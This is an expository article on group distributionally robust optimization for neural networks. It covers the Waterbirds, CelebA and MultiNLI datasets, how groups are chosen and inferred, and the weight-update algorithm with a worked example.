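# Training neural networks for their worst-performing subgroup: group distributionally robust optimization and its limits

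## Why networks with high average accuracy fail on some groups

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, trains a machine-learning model to do well on the part of its data where it would otherwise do worst. Ordinary training aims for low average error, whereas group DRO takes training data already divided into groups and concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the version that later work usually calls group DRO. They wanted to fix a common failure in which a neural network can be right on nearly all examples but repeatedly wrong on one small group.

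### What the average hides

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and predicts a label $y$. Its behaviour depends on parameters $\theta$, which training adjusts. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a number for how bad the prediction is on one example, near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The risk is the expected loss over the distribution $P$ that examples come from:

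$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Nobody has access to all of $P$, so the standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), uses the $n$ training examples in its place and looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on them. If the examples fall into groups, with $n_g$ examples and an average loss of $\hat R_g(\theta)$ in group $g$, that average is

$$\hat R(\theta) = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat R_g(\theta).$$

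Each group counts in proportion to its size, and a very small group hardly counts at all.

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset, Waterbirds, that makes this easy to see. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each image is labeled waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or landbird (all other birds). In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of landbirds appear on land. The background is a spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but may not when the network is used.

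*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists four groups in the 4,795 Waterbirds training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that gets all 56 waterbirds on land wrong and everything else right has a training accuracy of 98.8%. A model that ignores the bird and classifies by the background alone gets 56 + 184 = 240 images wrong. Its training accuracy is still 95.0%, even though its accuracy is zero on two of the four groups.

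Lowering the loss on a small group therefore does little to reduce the average loss that ERM minimizes. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.012 in the average and landbirds on land have a weight of 0.73, so lowering the loss on landbirds on land by 0.01 reduces the average as much as lowering the loss on waterbirds on land by about 0.62.

Real networks do use the bird to some extent, but their errors follow a similar pattern. In the slides for their 2020 conference talk, Sagawa and colleagues report that a network trained with ERM had test errors of 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. Weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, these errors average about 3%, and waterbirds on land contribute less than half a percentage point of that.

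The arithmetic explains why ERM tolerates the failure, but not why a network would pick up the background when the bird itself determines the label. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on features that are easy to learn. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyses this bias for linear classifiers fitted to the features of a trained network. When such a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, training moves towards the solution with the smallest weights that still keeps every example at least a fixed distance from the decision boundary. A feature that varies a lot across the data can achieve that distance with a small weight. Relying on direction $k$ to the extent $v_k$ carries a penalty of $v_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along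 that direction, so the penalty is smaller for high-variance directions. If the background is one of these directions, the classifier will rely on it even though a better feature is available.

They also tested this explanation by whitening the features, which gives every direction the same variance. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group by 13.5 percentage points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language dataset. Variance therefore seems to explain a good part of the failures involving bird backgrounds, but it seems a poor explanation of failures on text.

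### The three standard datasets

Most experiments on group DRO use Waterbirds and two larger datasets. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups in the larger datasets the same way as in Waterbirds, with one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
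| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 0.7% |

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2.0% of the men. A network can therefore use gender as a shortcut to predict that a man is not blond, but gender is much less useful for predicting a woman's hair color. A model that classified every man as not blond would lose 0.9 points of average accuracy.

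MultiNLI is a test of natural language inference. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and their word choice correlates with the right answer. Idrissi and colleagues found that the right answer is contradiction for 76.1% of examples whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", compared with 30.0% of the rest.

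Despite their resemblance, the datasets differ in how well a single cue predicts the label. The background alone gives the right label for 95% of Waterbirds images, but negation words occur in just 7% of MultiNLI pairs, so no model could reach high accuracy using them alone. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accordingly classifies MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, meaning that some attribute values are rare, rather than spurious correlations. A method that works on Waterbirds may therefore have a different effect on MultiNLI, and results on one are weak evidence about the other.

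Newer and larger models still do worse on some groups. Roder and Schweighofer gave the Waterbirds images to Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 2025 vision-language model that they had not trained on the task, and told it to ignore the background. It got 86.5% right overall and 70.6% on its worst group. CLIP, an older vision-language model, got 60.0% and 31.5%. Some of the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy may come from the label "waterbird", which is vague to a model that has seen no labelled examples, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the background.

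*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), a broader survey, found a similar pattern in 194 vision-language models, again without training them on the tasks. Models with more parameters tended to do better on ImageNet, the usual test of general image recognition (a rank correlation of 0.68). The correlation was weaker for the worst group in CelebA (0.48), and there was almost none (0.05) on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object in the picture both correlate with the type of car. The amount of training data was a better predictor on both datasets, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

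### When the proportions change

A hidden failure on 1.2% of the data matters more because that group's share can change. If the Waterbirds network from the slides is used where the four groups are equally common, its error rate within each group stays the same, but its average error rises from about 3% to about 17%.

This is subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups change between training and use but the distribution within each group does not. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying such changes, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write the training distribution as the mixture $\sum_g q_g^{\text{train}} P_g$ and the test distribution as $\sum_g q_g^{\text{test}} P_g$. The components $P_g$ are the same in both, and only the weights $q$ differ.

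Subpopulation shift differs from domain generalization, where the model is tested on data from sources that were absent from training. A tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals may be used at another hospital with different equipment, and an animal classifier may be used on pictures from a camera trap in a new place. There may be no way to weight the data from the training hospitals so that it matches the data from the new one.

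In practice, robustness to new group proportions and generalization to unseen groups can overlap. In one WILDS dataset of satellite images, the test data cover the same regions of the world as the training data but later years, so a model must be robust to new proportions of regions and also generalize to unseen years. A group can also be present in training but so rare that it is almost missing. Yang and colleagues extend the term "subpopulation shift" to include attributes that never occur in training. This extension matters for group DRO because a group without training examples has no training loss to minimize.

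### Training for the worst case

Someone who expects the proportions to change, but doesn't know how, can't simply reweight the data to match the future. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) handles this by naming a whole set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet, the uncertainty set, and minimizing the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; R_Q(\theta),$$

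where $R_Q(\theta)$ is the risk when examples come from $Q$ instead of $P$.

Training can be viewed as a game against an adversary. For any given model, the adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest expected loss, and training searches for the model that minimizes this worst-case loss. The appeal is that if the real test distribution lies in $\mathcal{Q}$, the model's risk there can't exceed the worst-case value.

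The kind of robustness depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. Much of the earlier work used all distributions within a distance $\delta$ of the training distribution, measured by an $f$-divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the best-known example). In effect, the adversary can raise or lower the weight of each example, as long as the total change stays within $\delta$.

The robust objective achieves surprisingly little for classification, as Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016; conference version 2018). When the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the adversary does the most damage by shifting weight from the examples the model gets right to the ones it gets wrong. The amount of damage depends on $\delta$ and the total share of mistakes, regardless of which examples the model gets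 wrong. So unless the worst-case error has already reached 100%, the model with the fewest mistakes on the training distribution also has the lowest worst-case error, and the robust objective ranks models just as the ordinary one does.

The divergence measure does not account for which group a model's errors fall in. In the Waterbirds dataset, a model that misclassifies only the 56 waterbirds on land is as robust by this measure as one that misclassifies only 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Yet the first model has zero accuracy on one group, while the second is above 98% on every group.

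Networks train on smooth losses because counting mistakes gives no usable gradient, but using a smooth loss doesn't fix the problem with the robust objective. Hu and colleagues showed that any point where the robust objective has zero gradient is also a zero-gradient point for ERM with a steeper loss, one that punishes large errors more. Training on the robust objective mostly adds sensitivity to outliers.

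Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, found the same excess of caution with text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on reviews, but one trained on 10% reviews and 90% newswire reached 43. They first tried training a model to do well on every subset of sentences above a certain size, a fifth of the training text in the run they report, and perplexity rose above 80. The hardest fifth can consist entirely of garbled sentences, and a model trained to predict those gets worse at predicting fluent text.

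Both teams fixed this by grouping examples and letting the adversary change only the weights of whole groups. Hu and colleagues let the user choose the groups, for example by class, subcategory, or time and place of collection. Oren and colleagues used an algorithm to sort sentences into ten topics. Together with a correction for topics that are inherently harder to predict, this cut perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training on the same mixture. It also cut perplexity by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, so the benefit can extend somewhat beyond pure subpopulation shift.

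Hu and colleagues still kept the group weights within a distance $\delta$ of their training values. For one common divergence (Pearson's) and a small enough $\delta$, the worst-case risk then has a simple form,

$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,\bigl(R_g(\theta) - R(\theta)\bigr)^2},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in training and $R_g$ its risk. This is the ordinary risk plus a penalty for unevenness between groups. In their experiments with linear models the penalty did its job at a price: on a letter-recognition dataset, with classes as groups, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5% while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

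Limiting the weights still leaves small groups poorly protected, however. With $\delta = 0.5$, the value they used, the formula puts the worst-case error of the Waterbirds network at about 7%, although its error on waterbirds on land is 40%. The adversary can't move much weight onto that group because it starts with only 1.2% of the weight. Sagawa and colleagues removed the limit and allowed every mixture of the groups, so the worst case is the group with the highest expected loss, however small it is.

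## Choosing the groups

Suppose the training data fall into $m$ groups, and the examples in group $g$ follow the distribution $P_g$. The uncertainty set in group DRO contains every mixture of these distributions:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Bigl\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1\Bigr\}.$$

The group weights $q_g$ set how common each group is. Weights equal to the groups' training frequencies give the training distribution. Other weights give distributions in which most or none of the waterbirds are on land.

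A model with risk $R_g(\theta)$ on group $g$ has risk $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$ on the mixture. This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the group with the highest risk has all the weight. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group:

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_g R_g(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the worst-group risk. Sagawa and colleagues estimate each group's risk by its average training loss $\hat R_g$ and minimize the largest of these averages:

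$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \hat R_g(\theta).$$

Group sizes don't appear in this formula, so the group of 56 waterbirds on land can determine its value as easily as the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Training requires a group label for every example, but the trained model predicts from the input alone.

### What the mixtures cover

If a network's highest error on any group is 40%, changing the group proportions cannot raise its average error above 40%. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the objective to patients grouped by which medical tests they had. The proportions of these groups can change as doctors change which tests they order.

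The mixtures can't include a group without training examples, since it has no $P_g$ in the sum. They also leave out changes inside a group. The training images of waterbirds on land contain a particular mix of species, and the mix may be different where the network is used. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the species within the smallest Waterbirds group. Most existing methods in the comparison lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, which uses an uncertainty set that also allows for changes within groups, held up better.

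A group's average can hide a failure just as the overall average can. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. A brightly coloured patch appeared in 48% of the benign images and made them very easy to classify. The network's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the only benign lesions counted were those that had needed a biopsy to diagnose. If all benign lesions were in one group, group DRO would not weight the difficult ones more heavily than the easy ones.

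### Combining the label with an attribute

The standard datasets define groups by label and spurious attribute together, and the Waterbirds counts show why neither is enough alone. The classifier that looks only at the background has a worst-group error of 5% if the groups are landbirds and waterbirds. If the groups are the two backgrounds, its worst-group error is 15%, because 184 of the 1,241 images with water backgrounds show landbirds. Its error is 100% on two of the four combined groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

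Combined groups also cover more kinds of change. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, give the example of a system that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site picked notes likely to contain such mentions for the training data, but once the system is in use, the site sends ordinary notes, where mentions are rarer. A mixture of the two sites can change the share of notes from each site but not how common mentions are within a site. A mixture of four groups, one for each combination of site and label, can change both, so it covers this example as long as notes with a given label from a given site otherwise stay the same.

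Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, argue that the groups should allow at least one mixture in which the spurious correlation disappears. Combined groups do, since giving them equal weights makes the attribute useless for predicting the label. Other groupings may not. In their example, an attribute $S$ and a label $Y$ are both 0 or 1, and the training data come in two groups, A and B:

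| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with $Y=1$ when $S=0$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share with $Y=1$ when $S=1$ | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose that both values of $S$ are equally common in each group, and give A the weight $w$ and B the weight $1-w$. Then

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}0) = \Bigl(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{w}{2}\Bigr) - \tfrac{w}{2} = \tfrac12.$$

The difference is one half for every $w$, so changing the weights of these groups can't remove the correlation.

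Zhou and colleagues built a grouping of CelebA with the same flaw. They put all the blond men in one group with 48,749 dark-haired women and no blond women, so extra weight on the blond men also strengthened the association between women and dark hair. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.1% with the usual four groups to 42.9% with this grouping, close to ERM's 40.1%.

That grouping was deliberately bad, but a natural one failed too. On a dataset of tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 56.0% when the groups combined the label with the dialect of English. With dialect alone it was 35.2%, about the same as ERM (34.3%). Someone whose only group information is an attribute such as dialect or hospital should therefore combine it with the label, which the training data already includes.

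### How many attributes to combine

Each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, records mentions of eight demographic identities. Combining all of them with the label would give $2^8 \times 2 = 512$ groups. The usual evaluation avoids this by using 16 overlapping groups, one for each pair of identity and label, but group DRO isn't designed for overlapping groups. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) therefore trained group DRO on four groups, which combined the label with whether the comment mentioned any identity. Averaging over all identities can then hide a failure on comments about one religion, for example.

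Finer groups also have fewer examples each. When Zhou and colleagues split the negation words in MultiNLI into two sets ("nobody" and "nothing" in one, "no" and "never" in the other), the smallest group shrank from about 1,500 examples to 215. If a group's true error rate is 20%, an estimate from 1,500 examples has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 2.7 points for 215 examples and 5.3 points for 56. The more small groups there are, the more likely it is that the highest measured error is due to chance.

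Sagawa and colleagues tested how well group DRO works when the groups are inexact. They trained on CelebA again, but replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes unrelated to the spurious correlation (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Hair color, lipstick and these four attributes defined $2^6 = 64$ groups. On the original four groups, the resulting model had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO trained with those groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong regularization.

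So most of the benefit remained, presumably because lipstick is a good enough stand-in for gender. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 7.8-point loss came from the stand-in and how much from the irrelevant attributes, because both changed at once. Zhou and colleagues got 42.9% on the same dataset. The comparison suggests that groups can be inexact and more numerous than necessary and still help, as long as some mixture of them largely breaks the correlation.

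A recent test on text also found little difference between coarse and fine groups. *STaR-DRO* (2026) uses a variant of group DRO to train a small Llama language model to mark passages and assign them codes and sub-codes. Grouping by code gave the best overall results, but grouping by sub-code or by both came close. The test covered only one model and one dataset. An extra attribute seems worth including if the network could plausibly use it as a shortcut and the smallest group stays large enough to measure.

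### When no training example has a group label

Group labels are often missing, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) names this as a practical drawback of group DRO. One way around the problem is to do without groups and let the adversary reweight single examples. CVaR DRO (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk) allows any weights on the $n$ training examples as long as none exceeds a cap:

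$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_i q_i = 1,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The maximum is the average loss on the hardest fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is among the adversary's options, so the CVaR loss is at least as high as the loss on each such group. Lowering it far enough would protect all of them, whatever they are. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed algorithms for this objective whose cost in gradient evaluations doesn't grow with the size of the training set, with guarantees for convex losses.

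However, the hardest examples mostly come from outside the worst-performing group. Liu and colleagues tracked the hardest fifth of examples ($\alpha = 0.2$) during training on Waterbirds. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of that fifth, and at some points it included only 20% of these birds. Oren and colleagues had found much the same problem with text.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a fixed list of hard examples. Their method, JTT (Just Train Twice), trains an ERM model for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and lists the training examples the model misclassifies. It then trains a second model on the training data with each listed example repeated several times. A model with limited training tends to rely on the background, so it misclassifies birds on unusual backgrounds especially often. With too much training, it would fit every example and the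 list would be empty.

On Waterbirds, the list caught 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data. About half of the list was waterbirds on water, perhaps because waterbirds are the rarer class. These examples helped too, since removing them lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Replacing every listed example with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the balance of groups, and the particular images matter little. Updating the list less often also helped. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, but 77.1% with updates every 10.

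CVaR DRO still needs group labels on a validation set to choose $\alpha$, and JTT needs them to choose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats. Environment inference, which looks for a split of the training data and treats the parts as groups, needs them too. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares against a version that trains group DRO on two inferred groups and chooses the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

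Sohoni and colleagues use no group labels, even for validation. Their method, GEORGE, trains an ERM model and takes the features from the layer before its output. It clusters these features within each class and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. It then keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

The features are likely to be informative because a network's prediction depends only on them. If the network is less accurate on one part of a class than on the rest, the features of that part must differ to some extent. The larger the difference in accuracy, the easier the parts are to separate.

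The clusters are still rough. The cluster that best matched the waterbirds on land contained about 91% of them, but they made up only about 19% of it. For the blond men in CelebA, the figures were 88% and 14%. GEORGE recovered only a small part of the benefit of group DRO on that dataset. When Sohoni and colleagues instead used features from a large pretrained image model, blond men made up about 93% of their cluster, and GEORGE nearly matched group DRO with true labels. But those features gave worse results on the other datasets, and a user without group labels would have trouble knowing which features to choose.

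Clustering within each class may be important as well. Zhou and colleagues clustered the tweets by their text, ignoring the labels, and group DRO on the eight clusters did no better than ERM. This fits the earlier argument for combining attributes with the label, although the text features may also have contributed to the poor result.

### When labels are few or doubtful

If it is possible to label a few hundred examples, a classifier can guess the groups of the rest. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier to predict the attribute and keep its probabilities instead of forcing each example into one group. If $\hat Q_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, their method, PG-DRO, minimizes

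$$\max_g\ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i} \hat Q_{ig}\,\ell_i, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i \hat Q_{ig},$$

apart from a correction for group size. The label is known, so only the attribute is uncertain. If the classifier puts the background of a waterbird photograph at 60% water and 40% land, the image counts as 0.6 of an example in one waterbird group and 0.4 in the other. This makes sense for Waterbirds, where some backgrounds really do show both.

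PG-DRO needs a small number of group labels, both to train the attribute classifier and to select the final model. With labels for 5% of the CelebA validation set (988 images), it had about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO with every label.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes two other methods for inferring groups, which group DRO can then use. SSA predicts attributes from a limited number of group labels, and GIC trains an attribute classifier with the help of a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions.

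*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) questions whether the classifier has to predict the attribute accurately. It tunes the group probabilities of PG-DRO directly, so that the model trained with them does well on validation data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small group-labelled set to weight each example that lacks a group label, without guessing its group. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of these examples had wrong class labels. The paper therefore recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the small set.

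Sometimes every example has a group label but the groups are wrong, as in the flawed CelebA grouping. For this case Zhou and colleagues proposed GC-DRO (group-conditional DRO), which changes the weights of examples within each group as well as the weights of the groups. Within a group, it raises the weights of the examples with the highest losses, much as CVaR DRO does, but the larger the group, the smaller the fraction of examples it does this for. It can therefore raise the weights of the blond men without also raising those of the dark-haired women in the same group. GC-DRO restored most of the lost accuracy on CelebA, although the researchers still used the correct groups on the validation set to select the model.

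### Newer ways to infer groups

Methods from 2025 and 2026 still need an assumption about how the network represents small groups, in place of the missing group labels. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for examples whose features are closer to the average of another class than to that of their own. A waterbird on land, for instance, may be closer to the typical landbird. They use the resulting split, which requires no group labels, to remove the spurious feature and refit the classifier.

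In their simplified model with two classes, the split is exactly right if

$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of examples whose attribute matches the label and $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the real one. When 95% of examples match, $B$ has to be above about 1.05. If the spurious feature is weaker than the real one, the method finds no minority examples in this model.

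*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, namely how much closer an example is to the average of its own class than to the average of the other. It splits the training data at the median of this measure and penalizes the network for relying on patterns that differ between the halves. The split comes from the network being trained, whereas older methods usually infer groups from a separate model. A median split can't isolate a group that makes up 1% of the data, so at best the group is more common in one half. ProME also needs group-labelled validation data to refit the last layer and to choose among versions of the network.

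*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses no group labels for training or validation. It clusters image features within each class, fine-tunes an image generator on the clusters, and adds generated images for the rare clusters. It then refits the last layer on a balanced set of generated images instead of group-labelled data. But Luo, Zhao and Liu point out that a rare cluster may reflect only unusual pose or lighting, in which case the extra images don't help the groups that matter.

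## Running the training algorithm

The worst-group objective depends on the average loss of every group, and computing those averages exactly would take a full pass through the training data for each step. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by letting both sides of the game against the adversary move in small steps:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g R_g(\theta).$$

Training updates the parameters to lower the weighted loss and the group weights to raise it, using rough estimates from a few examples for both. The derivative of the weighted loss with respect to the group weight $q_g$ is that group's loss, $R_g(\theta)$, so raising the weighted loss shifts weight towards the groups with the highest losses.

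### The update rule

Training usually starts with a weight of $1/m$ for every group. It needs two step sizes: the ordinary learning rate $\eta_\theta$ for the parameters and a second one, $\eta_q$, for the weights. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a group $g$, with all groups equally likely whatever their size.
2. Draw an example $(x, y)$ from that group.
3. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta; x, y))$.
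4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive. The loss is never negative, so a draw can't lower the weight of the group it comes from, even if that group is the easiest. But the algorithm draws all groups equally often, so over many draws the weights of groups with higher losses increase relative to the others.

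Drawing groups uniformly also makes the average gradient step proportional to $\sum_g q_g \nabla R_g(\theta)$, the gradient of the weighted loss. If examples were drawn at their natural frequencies instead, each group's term would also be multiplied by its share of the training data, which is 1.2% for waterbirds on land.

### A worked example

Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, their average losses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, and the weight step size is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example updates all four weights at once using the average losses. The weights are multiplied by $e^{0.01} = 1.010$, $e^{0.03} = 1.030$, $e^{0.04} = 1.041$ and $e^{0.2} = 1.221$. After renormalization, they are 0.235, 0.239, 0.242 and 0.284.

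One update changes little, but the changes compound. If the losses stay the same for ten updates, the fourth group ends up with about 65% of the weight. Now suppose that training has brought its loss down to 0.2, below the losses of the second and third groups, while the other losses haven't moved:

| Updates so far | Loss of group 4 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
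| 0 | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.235 | 0.239 | 0.242 | 0.284 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.097 | 0.119 | 0.132 | 0.652 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.127 | 0.156 | 0.631 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.164 | 0.404 | 0.404 |

The fourth group keeps most of the weight long after it has stopped being the worst. It takes 80 updates for the third group, now the worst, to draw level. The reason is that the weights depend on the sum of all past losses. With equal starting weights,

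$$q_g \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(\eta_q \sum_{t} \ell_g^{(t)}\Bigr),$$

where $\ell_g^{(t)}$ is the loss of group $g$ at update $t$. Ten updates with a loss of 2.0 built up a lead that a gap of 0.2 removes slowly.

In real training the delay is usually shorter, because the losses of groups with little weight tend to rise. The group weights stop changing when all groups have the same loss. If one group's loss can't fall as far as the others', its weight keeps growing towards 1, which is a reason to add offsets to the group losses.

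### Gradual changes and their cost

The weight step size controls how strongly the group weights respond to the groups' losses. At zero, the weights stay equal, and the method reduces to importance weighting, which fixes the weights in advance. At a very large value, the group with the highest loss immediately gets nearly all the weight.

Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm was close to the second extreme. It capped each topic's weight at $1/\alpha$ times the topic's share of the training data. In each round it ranked the topics by their average past loss and, starting with the worst, gave each the maximum weight until the weights added up to one. With $\alpha = 0.2$, almost every example counted either five times or not at all.

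Such a rule can shift a lot of weight in response to small differences in loss. Suppose that three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the text and have average losses of 35.1, 34.9 and 60. The third topic gets its maximum weight of 0.5, and the first gets the remaining 0.5. If the losses of the first two topics then swap, half of the total weight moves from the first topic to the second. Under the exponential rule with a step size of 0.1, a loss gap of 0.2 changes the ratio of two topics' weights by only 2% per update.

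Near-ties are common because the model with the lowest worst-group loss often has two or more groups tied for the highest loss. A rule that picks only the worst group at each step keeps switching between them, whereas gradually updated group weights can settle on a mixture. These weights also average out much of the noise in losses measured on a few examples.

Oren and colleagues found that their algorithm, which picks the worst groups outright, was unstable for small $\alpha$. It converged reliably once they kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 or higher, gave every topic at least a tenth of its normal weight, and ranked topics by a moving average that favors recent losses. Sagawa and colleagues also saw instability with the older algorithm in some settings, and they consider gradual updates important for both stability and their convergence guarantee.

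Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO's run time is within 5% of ordinary training's for the same number of epochs. Both methods spend nearly all their time computing the loss and its gradient. Updating the group weights takes only a few multiplications per group, while the network has millions of parameters to update. The 5% figure excludes time spent tuning settings, and group DRO has at least one more setting to tune.

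### Minibatches and small groups

In practice, each step uses a minibatch instead of a single example. The module *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO*, a published PyTorch implementation, computes the average loss of each group in the batch and uses these averages to update all the group weights. It then minimizes the weighted sum of the averages, treating the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. A group with no training examples keeps a weight of zero throughout training.

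Random batches from a skewed dataset often contain few or no members of a small group. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains an average of 1.5 images of waterbirds on land, and about 22% of batches contain none. On MultiNLI, about 79% of random batches of 32 contain no example from the smallest group.

When a batch contains no members of a group, the update to that group's weight depends on how the code handles the missing loss. If the code records a loss of zero, the group's factor is $e^0 = 1$ while the other groups' factors are larger, so its weight falls. In the worked example, the fourth group's weight would drop from 0.250 to 0.245 in such a batch, although its true loss is by far the highest. If a group has only one or two members in the batch, a single unusual image can determine its measured loss and then dominate the gradient.

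Sampling each group equally often largely solves this. The PyTorch module will not run without group-balanced sampling, and the sample commands that Sagawa and colleagues published with their code turn on group reweighting for all three datasets. A balanced Waterbirds batch has about 32 images from each group. MultiNLI has six groups and uses batches of 32, so each group has about five examples per batch, and roughly one batch in 57 still has no examples from at least one group.

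However, balanced sampling repeats images from small groups many times. In one pass of 4,795 draws from Waterbirds, each image of a waterbird on land comes up about 21 times, while each image of a landbird on land comes up about once every three passes. Over the 300 epochs in the sample command, the network would train on each of the 56 waterbird-on-land images more than 6,000 times. That makes them easy to memorize, so regularization matters more.

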